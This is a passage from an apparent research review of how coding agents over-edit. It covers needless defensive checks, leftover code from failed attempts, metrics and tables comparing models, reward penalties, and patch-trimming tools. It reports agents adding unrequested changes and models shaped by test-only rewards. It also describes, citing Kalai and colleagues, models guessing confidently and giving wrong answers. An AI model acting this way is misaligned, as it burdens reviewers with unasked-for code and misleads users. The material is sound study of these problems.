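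They measured edits in tokens, here the words, numbers and symbols of the code. The distance *d* between two versions of a function is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. A model's excess is then:

excess = d(model's fix, broken code) − d(known fix, broken code)

Suppose a 100-token function needs one token changed, and the model changes that token and adds 40 others. The distance from the original function is 41/140, or 0.29, for the model's version and 0.01 for the known fix, so the excess is 0.28.

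One function had an off-by-one boundary error. Changing a single line fixed it and passed all five tests. GPT-5.4's version passed the same tests, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60 to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Other models that reliably fixed this function inserted as few as two lines.

The models also differed widely across all 400 tasks. The last column shows how much a score for branching and nesting rose above that of the known fix:

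| Model, with reasoning on | Fixes that passed | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 |

The models that edited most had the lowest pass rates here, so the extra code doesn't seem to have helped. Telling models to preserve the original code also made their edits smaller without lowering the average pass rate.

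Much of the extra code was defensive. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label what was added in the 530 most extreme passing fixes, those with an excess of at least 0.5, and it labeled 64.2% as adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks. Across all 8,195 passing fixes from the same five models, the share works out at about 25%, which still makes defensive code the most common kind of over-editing in the study. GPT-5.5 also wrote 213 of the 530 extreme fixes, so it had a large influence on the results as both author and judge. About 81% of its extreme fixes were defensive, compared with 53% of those from the other four models.

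A developer who audited 100 fixes with a high excess found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and four were unclear.

The setting probably encouraged additions. The prompt told the model to "fix and complete" a function, which could suggest that something should be added. Some of the planted bugs were damaged guards, which made it plausible that other guards were missing. The model also had only one function to work from, so unlike an agent in a real project, it couldn't read the calling code to find out whether a check was needed.

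### Removing one change at a time

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) provide the strongest evidence that most of the code agents write is needed. For *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, they collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

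They divided each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests failed without a block, they counted it as needed. *Necessity precision* is the share of a patch's separate changes whose removal makes the tests fail:

necessity precision = needed changes / all changes

Suppose an agent fixes the crash on blank nicknames with a patch that changes code in five separate places. The tests load the greeting page for a member with a nickname and for one without, but don't cover emails, which also greet members by nickname:

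| Change | Tests without it | Counted as | Really needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for a blank nickname on the page | Fail | Needed | Yes |
| Defines a function that logs blank nicknames | Fail, because the page still calls it | Needed | No |
| Calls that function when the page loads | Pass | Unneeded | No |
| Checks for a missing user | Pass | Unneeded | No |
| Checks for a blank nickname in emails | Pass | Unneeded | Yes |

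The patch scores 2/5, or 0.4. Two of the five changes are needed, so the score happens to be right, but the method counted the logging function as needed instead of the email check. It counted the logging function because removing it alone breaks the line that calls it, although removing both would break nothing. It counted the email check as unneeded because no test covers emails.

The method can also miss a needless guard. In the greeting function with two checks, the guard against a missing user sits directly above the necessary check for a blank nickname. They form one block, so undoing it removes both checks, the tests fail, and the needless guard is counted as needed. This seriously limits the method's use for measuring defensive code, because an agent may well put an extra guard next to the one it was asked for.

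Developers' patches have the same problems, so Goel and colleagues graded those in the same way. Here are the results for both benchmarks, where "extra edits" means the blocks the tests didn't need plus, for SWE-bench Verified, all changes to test files:

| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity precision of agents' code | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Necessity precision of developers' code | 0.864 | 0.785 |
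| Extra edits that were tests | 61% | 26% |
| Extra edits that were code | 21% | 58% |
| Extra edits that were documentation | 13% | 12% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to what Luo and colleagues had found. The ratio was only 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and only three left clearly more, all versions of Gemini Flash.

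The average score of 0.887 makes many of the patches look leaner than they were, because a patch with only one block of code automatically scores 1, and more than half of the agents' patches had only one. Among patches with at least two blocks, agents averaged about 0.75 and developers 0.73. On average, then, the tests didn't need about a quarter of the code in these larger patches.

SWE-bench Verified is contaminated, so agents may also have matched developers' scores there by copying some of their fixes from memory. Agents also matched developers on DeepSWE, where memorization is a less likely explanation because the tasks are original. But on those longer tasks, most of the surplus was code, and patches had about six times as many blocks. A user who asks for a whole feature will therefore have to read much more unneeded code than they would expect from the SWE-bench figures.

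### Are the extra tests unnecessary?

SWE-bench restores the project's test files before grading, so removing a test from a patch can't change the result. Goel and colleagues therefore had no way to grade test changes and counted them all as extra, so the 61% figure doesn't mean that tests make up 61% of agents' waste.

Researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in agents' code across 271 tasks to check how useful the agents' tests were. The tests that agents added caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. Agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

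The added tests were useful as a group, and a maintainer might have asked for them anyway, but some may have been redundant. If an agent writes six tests and two of them catch every bug, all six count as useful, because the researchers didn't remove tests one at a time as they did with code.

### What unneeded code does

A block that the tests don't need may still do something useful. To check, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code directly. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. Of 3,559 blocks that the tests didn't need, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or swallowing an exception. The other 11% were duplicate checks or guards that had no effect.

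In 35.5% of cases, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the agent had apparently done something the developer also wanted but the tests didn't check. In 44.6%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, which suggests nobody asked for the change. In most of the other cases where behavior changed, the evidence was mixed or matched neither version.

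The comparison with developers depends on which of these blocks count as needed:

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes the tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes the tests fail or removes behavior the developer's patch also has | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes the tests fail or changes behavior in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The second rule reverses the result, from a 2.3-point lead for agents to a 4.5-point lead for developers. This rule is the best of the three at finding work that nobody requested, but it favors developers because any block of theirs that changes behavior matches their own patch and automatically counts as needed. An agent that made a different but equally sensible choice gets no such credit. The fairest interpretation is that agents make more changes than developers wanted, but write no more code that does nothing.

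The 11% figure is also too low as an estimate of needless guards. If a script calls the greeting function with no user, the function returns "Hello" with the missing-user check and crashes without it. The check therefore counts as changing behavior, even though the login code means that no real visitor could see the difference. Many defensive checks could be among the 89%, because they exist to change what happens on inputs that the program never receives.

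Most unneeded code changes what the program does, so reviewers can't safely skim it. They have to work out whether they want the new behavior.

### Leftovers or part of the fix?

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary code to the way agents search for a solution. An agent tries one idea after another, running the tests each time, and stops when they pass. It has no reason to go back and delete what didn't work. The paper defines removable code as the difference in length between the patch and the shortest version of it that still does the task.

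The main example is a memory leak in Linux. An agent changed 21 lines over three attempts, but only three of those lines were needed, and the human fix consisted of the same three. Of the four unnecessary edits, two came from the first two attempts, which failed, and two came from the third, which succeeded. Abandoned ideas therefore explain only half of the unnecessary edits, even in this example.

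The program that Mathai and colleagues built, TRIM, gives a rough idea of how common such leftovers are. It first tries to remove everything the agent changed between two test runs, then tries smaller pieces. These are the results for four agents on Linux bugs:

| Agent | Lines removed as whole attempts | Lines removed in total |
|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% |
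| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% |

Between a third and two-thirds of the removable lines were removed as whole attempts. The rest were mixed in with edits that the fix needed. Some of these lines could also be leftovers, but others could be guards that the agent wrote along with the fix.

By contrast, Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote most of their unneeded code while applying the fix. They replayed each agent's session to find the step that last wrote each block, and had a language model label the purpose of that step. Of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83% came from steps that applied the fix and 11% from steps that revised it. Only 154, or 3.9%, came from steps that explored the code, reproduced the bug or tested an idea.

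However, these results conflict less than they seem to, because Goel and colleagues label a failed fix as a fix. They define a fix step as one that applies the change the agent presents as its solution. Suppose an agent thinks a missing user caused the crash, so it adds a guard to the greeting function. The tests still fail, so it adds the check for a blank nickname and leaves the guard in place. Mathai and colleagues would call the guard a leftover from the search. Goel and colleagues would probably credit it to a fix step, because the agent thought it was the solution when adding it. They also assign a block to the last step that changed it, so an experiment that the agent later tidied up can count as part of the fix.

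The result depends on how steps are labeled. If steps that revised a fix count as part of the search, the search's share of unneeded code rises from 3.9% to 14.8%. Counting failed first attempts too would raise it further, by an unknown amount. No person checked the labels, but a second language model agreed with 84.4% of them in a sample.

Other findings are mixed on whether abandoned attempts add much surplus. Only about a tenth of the code blocks in the Copilot patches came from revising a fix, which suggests that these agents usually didn't make many attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM couldn't shorten 237 of 327 patches. Both findings suggest that abandoned attempts are a minor source of surplus on these tasks. But Luo and colleagues found that systems that revised their patches repeatedly made 406% more changes than developers, compared with 96% more for systems that didn't. A few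 very large patches inflate those averages, and the systems differed in other ways, but repeated revision was still associated with larger patches.

Goel and colleagues found that most of the unneeded code was already there when each agent's own tests first passed. This rules out later polishing as the main source. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, failed fixes and needless guards, because an agent would have written both by then.

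The studies may disagree partly because they tested different agents. For SWE-bench, Mathai and colleagues used patches by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, running in SWE-agent. Reproduction scripts made up about half of the lines TRIM removed. Goel and colleagues studied mostly newer models in another tool and found that such scripts almost never remained in the final patch. Newer agents may clean up their scratch files but still leave failed fixes in the code.

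Researchers could settle the rest by using test results instead of labels. For each unneeded block, they would check whether the agent wrote it before a failed test run and then made the tests pass by changing something else. They wouldn't need to run new agents, because Goel and colleagues already have recordings of the sessions.

Leftover code comes from an agent trying something and not removing it, so it differs from defensive elaboration, which an agent adds to avoid blame. A grader that ignores surplus code would let agents keep leaving old code behind and adding unnecessary guards, but a harsh penalty for missing checks would encourage only the guards.

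### How much of the surplus is defensive

The results of Goel and colleagues give rough limits on the number of needless guards in ordinary bug fixes. There was one for every 16 patches if only the 408 inert blocks count, and one for every three if every block that failed the second rule in the table was a needless guard. The true figure is probably between these, plus an unknown number of guards that went undetected because they sat next to necessary code.

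Even the higher figure for SWE-bench is modest. It is too low to suggest that agents wrap every line in error handling, although a programmer who reviews ten patches a day would still see several unneeded blocks. Defensive code was far more common in the fixes that Zhu and colleagues collected, but those models couldn't investigate and most of them were older. Nobody has counted guards separately for longer tasks.

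None of these studies can show why agents produce unnecessary work, because they all measure finished models. The models' patches would look the same if the models had imitated cautious developers or misjudged what input a program will receive.

Unnecessary code seems to come from the model rather than the software around it. When Goel and colleagues compared patches by the same models in other coding tools, necessity precision changed by less than 0.02. Differences between models were larger. At almost the same success rate on SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task and Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34. That gap must come from how the companies built the models, but the cause is hard to isolate because the models differ in data, size and rewards, and the companies don't publish their graders.

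One result gives weak support to the idea that training on tests causes agents to leave unneeded code. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between success and necessity precision), and training harder to pass tests might well produce both traits. But the correlation was only −0.10 on SWE-bench Verified, and the 17 models in the DeepSWE comparison came from only a few companies, so they are far from independent examples.

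Most of these measurements also leave out failed patches, which hides many omission errors. If an agent forgets to check for a blank nickname and fails the test, its patch never enters the sample. If a guard occasionally makes a patch pass, successful patches will also contain more guards on average than the agent's patches overall. Studies of successful patches can therefore count additions, but they can't show whether agents add unnecessary code more often than they omit necessary code.

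Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to make smaller fixes by penalizing extra edits. This shows that a reward can reduce over-editing, but it is only weak evidence that a reward caused the over-editing.

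## Changing the reward so that surplus costs something

The most direct way to reduce surplus code is to penalize it during training. Researchers have tried such penalties on bug fixes, reasoning and written answers, and they usually make a model's output shorter. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder, because one that is too small leaves the surplus in place, while one that is too large teaches the model to leave out things the task needs.

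### Ways to write the penalty

The simplest penalty depends only on size:

reward = pass − λ · lines changed

Here *pass* is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, and λ is the number of points lost per line. This reward is easy to compute because nobody has to judge which lines are useful, but it deducts as many points for a necessary line as for a needless one.

Developers can instead count the two errors separately:

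penalty = w_o · omission errors found + w_a · addition errors found

Wu, Hu and colleagues took roughly this approach when they trained separate reward models for irrelevant and missing content. The weights have to allow for errors that the grader overlooks. In the earlier example, harms of 10 for a missing check and 1 for a needless one led to a 2% threshold instead of 9%, because the grader noticed half of the missing checks but only a tenth of the needless ones. Dividing each harm by its detection rate gives weights of 20 and 10, which restore the 9% threshold. The penalty for a missing check should therefore be twice the penalty for a needless one, even though the harm is ten times as large.

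Developers can also reward both coverage, the share of the requirements that a response meets, and *precision*, the share of the response that is necessary. Adding material can raise coverage, but unnecessary material lowers precision.

### One penalty that helps and one that hurts

Suppose an agent is editing the greeting function and can't tell which checks the program needs. It sees a 1% chance that a user can be missing and a 30% chance that a nickname can be blank. With a 9% threshold, it should add only the nickname check. Each check takes two lines, and hidden tests cover every check that the program needs, so adding a check gains *p* points on average and costs 2λ:

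| Check | Chance it is needed | Right choice | No penalty | 0.02 points per line | 0.2 points per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing user | 1% | Leave out | Adds | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Blank nickname | 30% | Add | Adds | Adds | Leaves out |

The smaller penalty corrects the agent's behavior. The larger one deducts 0.4 points for the nickname check, which has an expected gain of only 0.3, so the agent drops it. That is a bad decision because the expected real harm is 3 (30% of 10) without the check and 0.7 (70% of 1) with it.

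The right penalty also depends on how many of the program's necessary checks the tests cover. If they covered only a tenth, the nickname check would gain 0.03 points on average, and even the smaller penalty would eliminate the check. The tests would rarely reveal that it was missing, so the developers might see shorter patches and an almost unchanged pass rate.

### Length penalties that cost accuracy

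Penalizing a model for each token can make it cut so much of the reasoning it writes before answering that its accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on math problems. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 0.005 points per token. After 50 training steps, its average response to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

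The formula rewarded this tradeoff. Before training, the model's average reward was 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4, or about 0.15. After training, it was 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4, or about 0.21. The penalty was too large, because the model got a higher reward after becoming less accurate.

A milder penalty can avoid this. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a small length penalty shortened several models' answers while preserving their accuracy. But developers who raise a penalty gradually may get little warning before accuracy falls, since *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that it collapses once answers become shorter than a model needs.

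It also matters which answers the penalty applies to. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity in all answers with rewarding it only in correct ones. The second approach produced shorter and more accurate answers, because a wrong answer no longer earned credit for being short. Even so, *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) warns that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance, and the standard formula it analyzes already limits the penalty to correct answers.

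Hard problems may need long answers, so *PACE* (2026) reduces the length penalty on problems that the model usually fails. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes a method that switches the penalty off when accuracy drops. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) concentrates the penalty on the reasoning steps that contribute least, which targets needless material more closely than penalizing overall length does.

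These results apply only loosely to code. A model uses its written reasoning to find the answer, so shortening the reasoning can cause mistakes, whereas a check in a finished patch doesn't help the agent think. But every math problem has a known answer, so the researchers could see the mistakes immediately. A missing check that no test covers would not show up in an agent's score.

### Training a model to make smaller fixes

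Zhu and colleagues tried an edit penalty on code. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 4,141 programs that they had broken in one to ten places. In reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each program and earned a reward based on the same measure of excess as before:

reward = 0.1 − excess, if the fix passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

They compared this with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the known fixes. Rejection sampling had the model write eight fixes for each program and then trained it on the three smallest that passed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer its smallest passing fix to its largest.

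The researchers tested each version on the kinds of bug it had trained on and on 20 unfamiliar kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. The last column shows scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the original model scored 32.6%:

| Training method | Familiar bugs fixed | Unfamiliar bugs fixed | Excess on unfamiliar bugs | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
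| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning fixed nearly all the familiar bugs but fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones. The tiny amount of unnecessary editing measured for it is misleading, because the measure includes only fixes that passed. The other methods fixed about the same share of unfamiliar bugs, but reinforcement learning made the smallest edits and was the only method that didn't weaken the model's general programming ability. It kept this advantage with only eight attempts per program.

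To isolate the effect of the penalty, Zhu and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. That model fixed 73.5% of the unfamiliar bugs with an average excess of 0.189, so adding the penalty cut the excess by almost three-quarters. The penalized model also fixed 4.7 percentage points more bugs, but this gain is less certain because it is only about 19 of the 400 test programs. In another version of the experiment, every program had exactly one bug. Training with the penalty cut the original model's excess from 0.089 to 0.024 but barely changed its success rate, which rose from 74.5% to 75.3%. These results suggest that the penalty made fixes much smaller without making them less reliable.

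When Zhu and colleagues penalized added branches and nesting in the reward, the model's fixes added slightly more complexity than under the correctness-only reward (0.769 against 0.677). The penalty might have been expected to discourage guards, since every guard adds a branch, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that the measure is too coarse for such small repairs.

These tasks also suited an edit penalty unusually well, because a correct fix was always close to the broken code. A reward based on edit size alone led to a 77.5% success rate, which Zhu and colleagues attribute largely to how they built the tasks. If a correct fix required adding twenty lines, the same penalty would push the model away from it.

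The habit of making small edits carried over to real Java bugs, where the average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and the success rate changed little, from 7.4% to 7.0%. With so few successful fixes, this is weak evidence about difficult repairs.

### When a failed fix earns more than a working one

The formula that Zhu and colleagues used is flawed because it can score a working fix below a failed one. A failed fix earns −0.2, and a working fix earns less than that if its excess is above 0.3. The fix in the earlier example, which added 40 needless tokens to a 100-token function, has an excess of 0.28 and earns −0.18, slightly more than a failure. With 45 needless tokens it earns −0.21, so the model would earn more by leaving the bug in place.

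Zhu and colleagues mention this effect, and their model still learned to fix bugs, presumably because small fixes were always possible. On a harder task, the only attempts that work might be bulky, and training would then favor failed attempts. The simplest remedy is to score failure lower. Excess is at most 1, so if a failed fix scored −1, every working fix would score higher.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, built such a guarantee into a reward for agents that work on whole projects. The model compares its own attempts that had the same test result. Better attempts gain a small bonus, and worse ones lose points. The adjustment is at most a₁ for attempts that passed and a₀ for attempts that failed. Since a₀ + a₁ is less than 1, a passing attempt always earns more than a failing one. The instructions for comparing passing attempts favor targeted fixes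 without unnecessary changes. However, training worked best when the researchers adjusted only the failed attempts, so they set a₁ to zero in their main experiments, and passing patches earned the same reward whether or not they included unnecessary changes.

### A small penalty for correct fixes only

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, avoided the same flaw by penalizing only correct fixes, and only lightly:

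reward = 1 − β · P, if the fix is correct

reward = 0, if it is not

*P* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the size of the fix relative to the other correct fixes in its group. With β at 0.05, every correct fix gets a reward of at least 0.95. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts in a group are correct, so the model first has to learn to fix the bug.

This design also helps on easy tasks, where every attempt passes and tests alone therefore can't remove a habit of adding clutter. The edit penalty still distinguishes smaller fixes from larger ones, and developers can calculate it without knowing the ideal fix.

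Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. Here, a *precise* fix is one that is correct and changes no more than the reference fix:

| Training | Python, correct | Python, precise | Verilog, correct | Verilog, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
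| Correctness and edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The correctness-only row is the best evidence so far that a reward can cause over-editing. Rewarding correctness alone, regardless of edit size, made the model better at fixing bugs but much worse at fixing them precisely. Adding the penalty removed this side effect without reducing correctness.

But the experiment measured edits in general, and over-editing doesn't always mean adding guards. In one example from Ke and colleagues, the correctness-only model replaced a rounding function with a version about half as long. The new version rounds some negative numbers incorrectly. It also removes a check for empty input, which was needless because the original converts the input to a number before the check, so an empty input crashes it first. Ke and colleagues also criticize the new version for not handling empty input, though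 the original didn't handle it either.

The penalty had to stay small. When Ke and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.25, the share of correct Python fixes fell from 91.2% to 88.8%, slightly below the result with no penalty. The share of precise fixes also fell, from 81.6% to 77.9%. They add that the best settings depend on how difficult the data is.

Developers may not always need to retrain a model to reduce its excess. Zhu and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-14B a budget of three changed lines cut its excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and barely changed its success rate. But such instructions can also reduce correctness. When Ke and colleagues told GPT-4 to make minimal changes, its precise Verilog fixes rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, while its correct ones fell from 69.5% to 56.0%.

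### Rewarding precision alongside coverage

An edit penalty requires existing code to compare with, which an explanation or a new program doesn't have. Ryu and colleagues developed a reward called FORK that judges each part of a response instead. A language model splits the response into *n* units of about a sentence each. A grader then marks each unit as necessary or not (N = 1 or 0) and as factually correct or not (C = 1 or 0):

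precision = (1/n) · Σ N·C

The reward combines precision with *recall*, another name for weighted coverage of the rubric:

reward = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

If β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and a higher β gives recall more weight.

The grader uses the rubric to decide which units of a response are necessary. Each criterion is worth one credit, split equally among the units that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter of a credit. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the response.

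Say a rubric for the greeting patch lists six useful features. A short patch has one part for each feature, and a padded patch adds three needless parts. Both have full coverage. With β at 1, the short patch scores 1, while the padded one has a precision of 6/9 and scores 0.8. A patch with the six useful parts and fifty needless guards would score 0.19.

However, the method depends on a sensible rubric. If the rubric also required a guard against a missing user, a log message and a comment on every check, those three additions would count as necessary, and the padded patch would score higher.

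Ryu and colleagues tested several rewards on medical questions, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-5.4 judged the results, and compared each trained model's answers with the original model's without seeing the rubric:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the original | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
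| Coverage, with heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| Coverage, with added criteria for necessity and accuracy | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Giving more weight to absence criteria barely helped, and adding a criterion that every part of the answer should be necessary didn't help much either. Such a criterion is probably too blunt, because an answer gains nothing by dropping only half of its padding. FORK instead rewards the model for each needless sentence it removes.

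In exchange, FORK's coverage fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. With β at 1.25, Ryu and colleagues recovered all of the lost coverage and still had a precision of 49.0%. Combining the two scores with a simple average raised precision to 55.3% but lowered coverage to 26.2%, so the model was leaving out required points to avoid surplus ones. On science questions, FORK with β at 1.25 lowered coverage by one point, and GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to the original model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the coverage-only reward.

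An unnecessary check can introduce an error into a correct solution. In one example, Ryu and colleagues asked for the work done by a force on a particle moving around a circle. The model trained for coverage correctly calculated 2π, then added a verification step that wrongly described the force as conservative, which would make the work zero. It kept the right answer but left the contradiction in its explanation. The model trained with FORK ended its answer at 2π.

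FORK takes more computation than a length penalty because the grader has to match sentences to criteria, set a threshold and check facts for every response. The grader's judgments of necessity are also not very reliable. Their correlation with those of three stronger models was only 0.53, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. The preference figures come from a language model whose instructions included rating conciseness. With different instructions, the judge preferred FORK's answers even more often, 84.8% of the time. Nobody has tested the method with human readers or with code.

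### Scoring a wrong answer below no answer

Kalai and colleagues made a related proposal for factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. When they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

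Scoring wrong answers below abstentions would remove the incentive to guess, as it did in the logic-puzzle experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The usual scoring favors answering over abstaining, much as it favors adding a check to code over leaving it out. But a needless check is harder to penalize than a wrong answer, because a benchmark has an answer key that identifies wrong answers, while a patch with a needless check can be entirely correct.

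Kalai and colleagues also argue that the main benchmarks have to change, because adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough. On most leaderboards, a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Companies that train agents to write leaner patches face the same problem. If the training lowers an agent's score by a point on a popular coding benchmark, customers will see the lower score but not the cleaner code. Goel and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report both an agent's success rate and how much of its code was necessary.

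### Who should choose the weights

Any of these rewards requires somebody to decide how much worse a missing check is than a needless one, which depends on the program. In a prototype, a missing check might do twice as much harm as a needless one, so an agent should add a check only if the chance of needing it is above 33%. In a payment system, it might do a hundred times as much, which lowers the threshold to 1%. A check with a 10% chance of being needed therefore belongs in the payment system but not in the prototype, and an agent trained with one fixed ratio will get at least one of them wrong.

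AI companies set this ratio through their choice of graders, whether or not they realize it. They don't know what each customer's program is for, but the people who run it do. A company could therefore vary the ratio across training tasks, state it in each task's instructions and score the agent accordingly, so that each project could later state its own. The training would be essential, since Mohamadi and colleagues found that announcing a penalty alone had very little effect on models' answers.

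Letting customers choose the ratio creates a conflict of interest. Developers have to read the needless checks, but users may lose money when a payment system lacks a check it needs. A developer tired of clutter could pick a ratio that saves reading time but puts users at greater risk. For code that handles money or safety, AI companies therefore have a reason to set a minimum level of caution that a project can't lower.

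### From single functions to whole projects

The experiments that trained models with edit penalties used short programs. The functions in Zhu and colleagues' main benchmark averaged about 10 lines. An agent that builds a new feature may have to write hundreds of lines, and nobody knows the smallest patch that would work.

On whole projects, a penalty on size would mostly fall on changes other than surplus code. Goel and colleagues divided agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified into 30,265 changes, and only about 13% were code that the tests didn't need. The rest were needed code, tests, documentation and other edits. If an agent lost points for every change, it could avoid much of the penalty by writing no tests, although tests are often useful. Developers could exempt tests, but the median model already changed fewer lines of code than human developers did on these tasks, so a strong penalty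 might lead agents to leave out code that the program needs. Longer tasks have more surplus code to remove.

Instructions also seem to work less well on whole projects than on single functions. Goel and colleagues report that *Refine After Generation* found that telling agents to keep patches minimal barely helped. Training might succeed where instructions fail, but this finding is a reason not to assume that results for single functions will carry over to whole projects.

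Published methods for training agents that work on whole projects often ignore surplus code. *SWE-Master* (2026), for instance, starts from an all-or-nothing reward for passing the tests. A fair trial of a surplus penalty would use stricter tests for the final evaluation than for training. Otherwise the agent could drop needed checks that the training tests don't cover, and the researchers would count the shorter patches as an improvement. The penalty would also be better targeted if it covered only changes that developers can remove without breaking anything.

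## Testing whether each addition is needed

Developers have to find surplus code before they can penalize it alone or delete it from a finished patch. Goel and colleagues measured patches by removing one block at a time and restoring it before removing the next. A tool that shortens patches instead leaves a block out if the tests still pass, then tries the next removal on the shortened patch.

Keeping each removal helps with changes that depend on each other. In the earlier greeting patch, a needless logging function counted as needed because another line called it. A tool that keeps its removals can delete the call first and then the function. If it repeats the search until it can remove nothing else, the result is *one-minimal*, meaning that removing any single remaining change makes the tests fail.

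On the same patch, though, the tool would also delete the check for blank nicknames in emails, because no test covers emails.

### Searching through an agent's attempts

A patch with five separate changes has 32 possible subsets, and one with 20 has more than a million, so a tool can't test every subset of a large patch. TRIM, the program by Mathai and colleagues, uses the record of the agent's session to reduce the number of test runs. It tries removing whole attempts first, then all the remaining edits to a file, and finally single edits. It accepts a removal only if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter.

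In the Linux memory leak described earlier, TRIM removes the first two of the agent's three attempts, one after the other, and the fix still works. It also removes two of the three edits in the last attempt without breaking anything, leaving only the three necessary lines of the original 21.

Mathai and colleagues' results for the four agents, 17.9% to 32.9%, are the share of the whole patch that was removed, because their formula divides by the patch's full length. They describe these figures as the share of surplus removed, which must be higher. Calculating that share would require knowing the length of the shortest patch that would work.

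An older method called delta debugging, which searches the patch without using the session record, cut one agent's patches by 31.5%, about as much as TRIM did (32.9%). But it needed about 5,200 test runs, compared with 2,600 for TRIM, which matters when each run takes half an hour. Asking a model to shorten the patches worked much worse. Gemini 3 Flash could run the same tests, but cut the patches by only 10.5% to 13.4% with the most effective prompt. Depending on the agent and the prompt, 3.8% to 44.9% of its attempts were unusable, for example because the bug came back or the patch got longer.

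TRIM rarely broke a fix. On SWE-bench Verified, 327 of 330 patches (99%) still passed the hidden tests after TRIM ran. That rate slightly overstates how safe it is to shorten patches, because TRIM left 237 of them unchanged. Of the 93 it shortened, three failed, or about 3%.

### Checks for rare failures

A check for a rare failure looks unnecessary if the tests never trigger that failure. Google's rollout never ran the code path that later crashed its service, so a check for the blank fields that caused the crash would have seemed safe to remove throughout the rollout.

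How much a passing test proves depends on how likely the tests were to notice the missing check. Let *p* be the chance that the program needs the check, and *c* the chance that the tests would fail without it if it is needed. If the tests pass without the check, the chance that the program needs it becomes:

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

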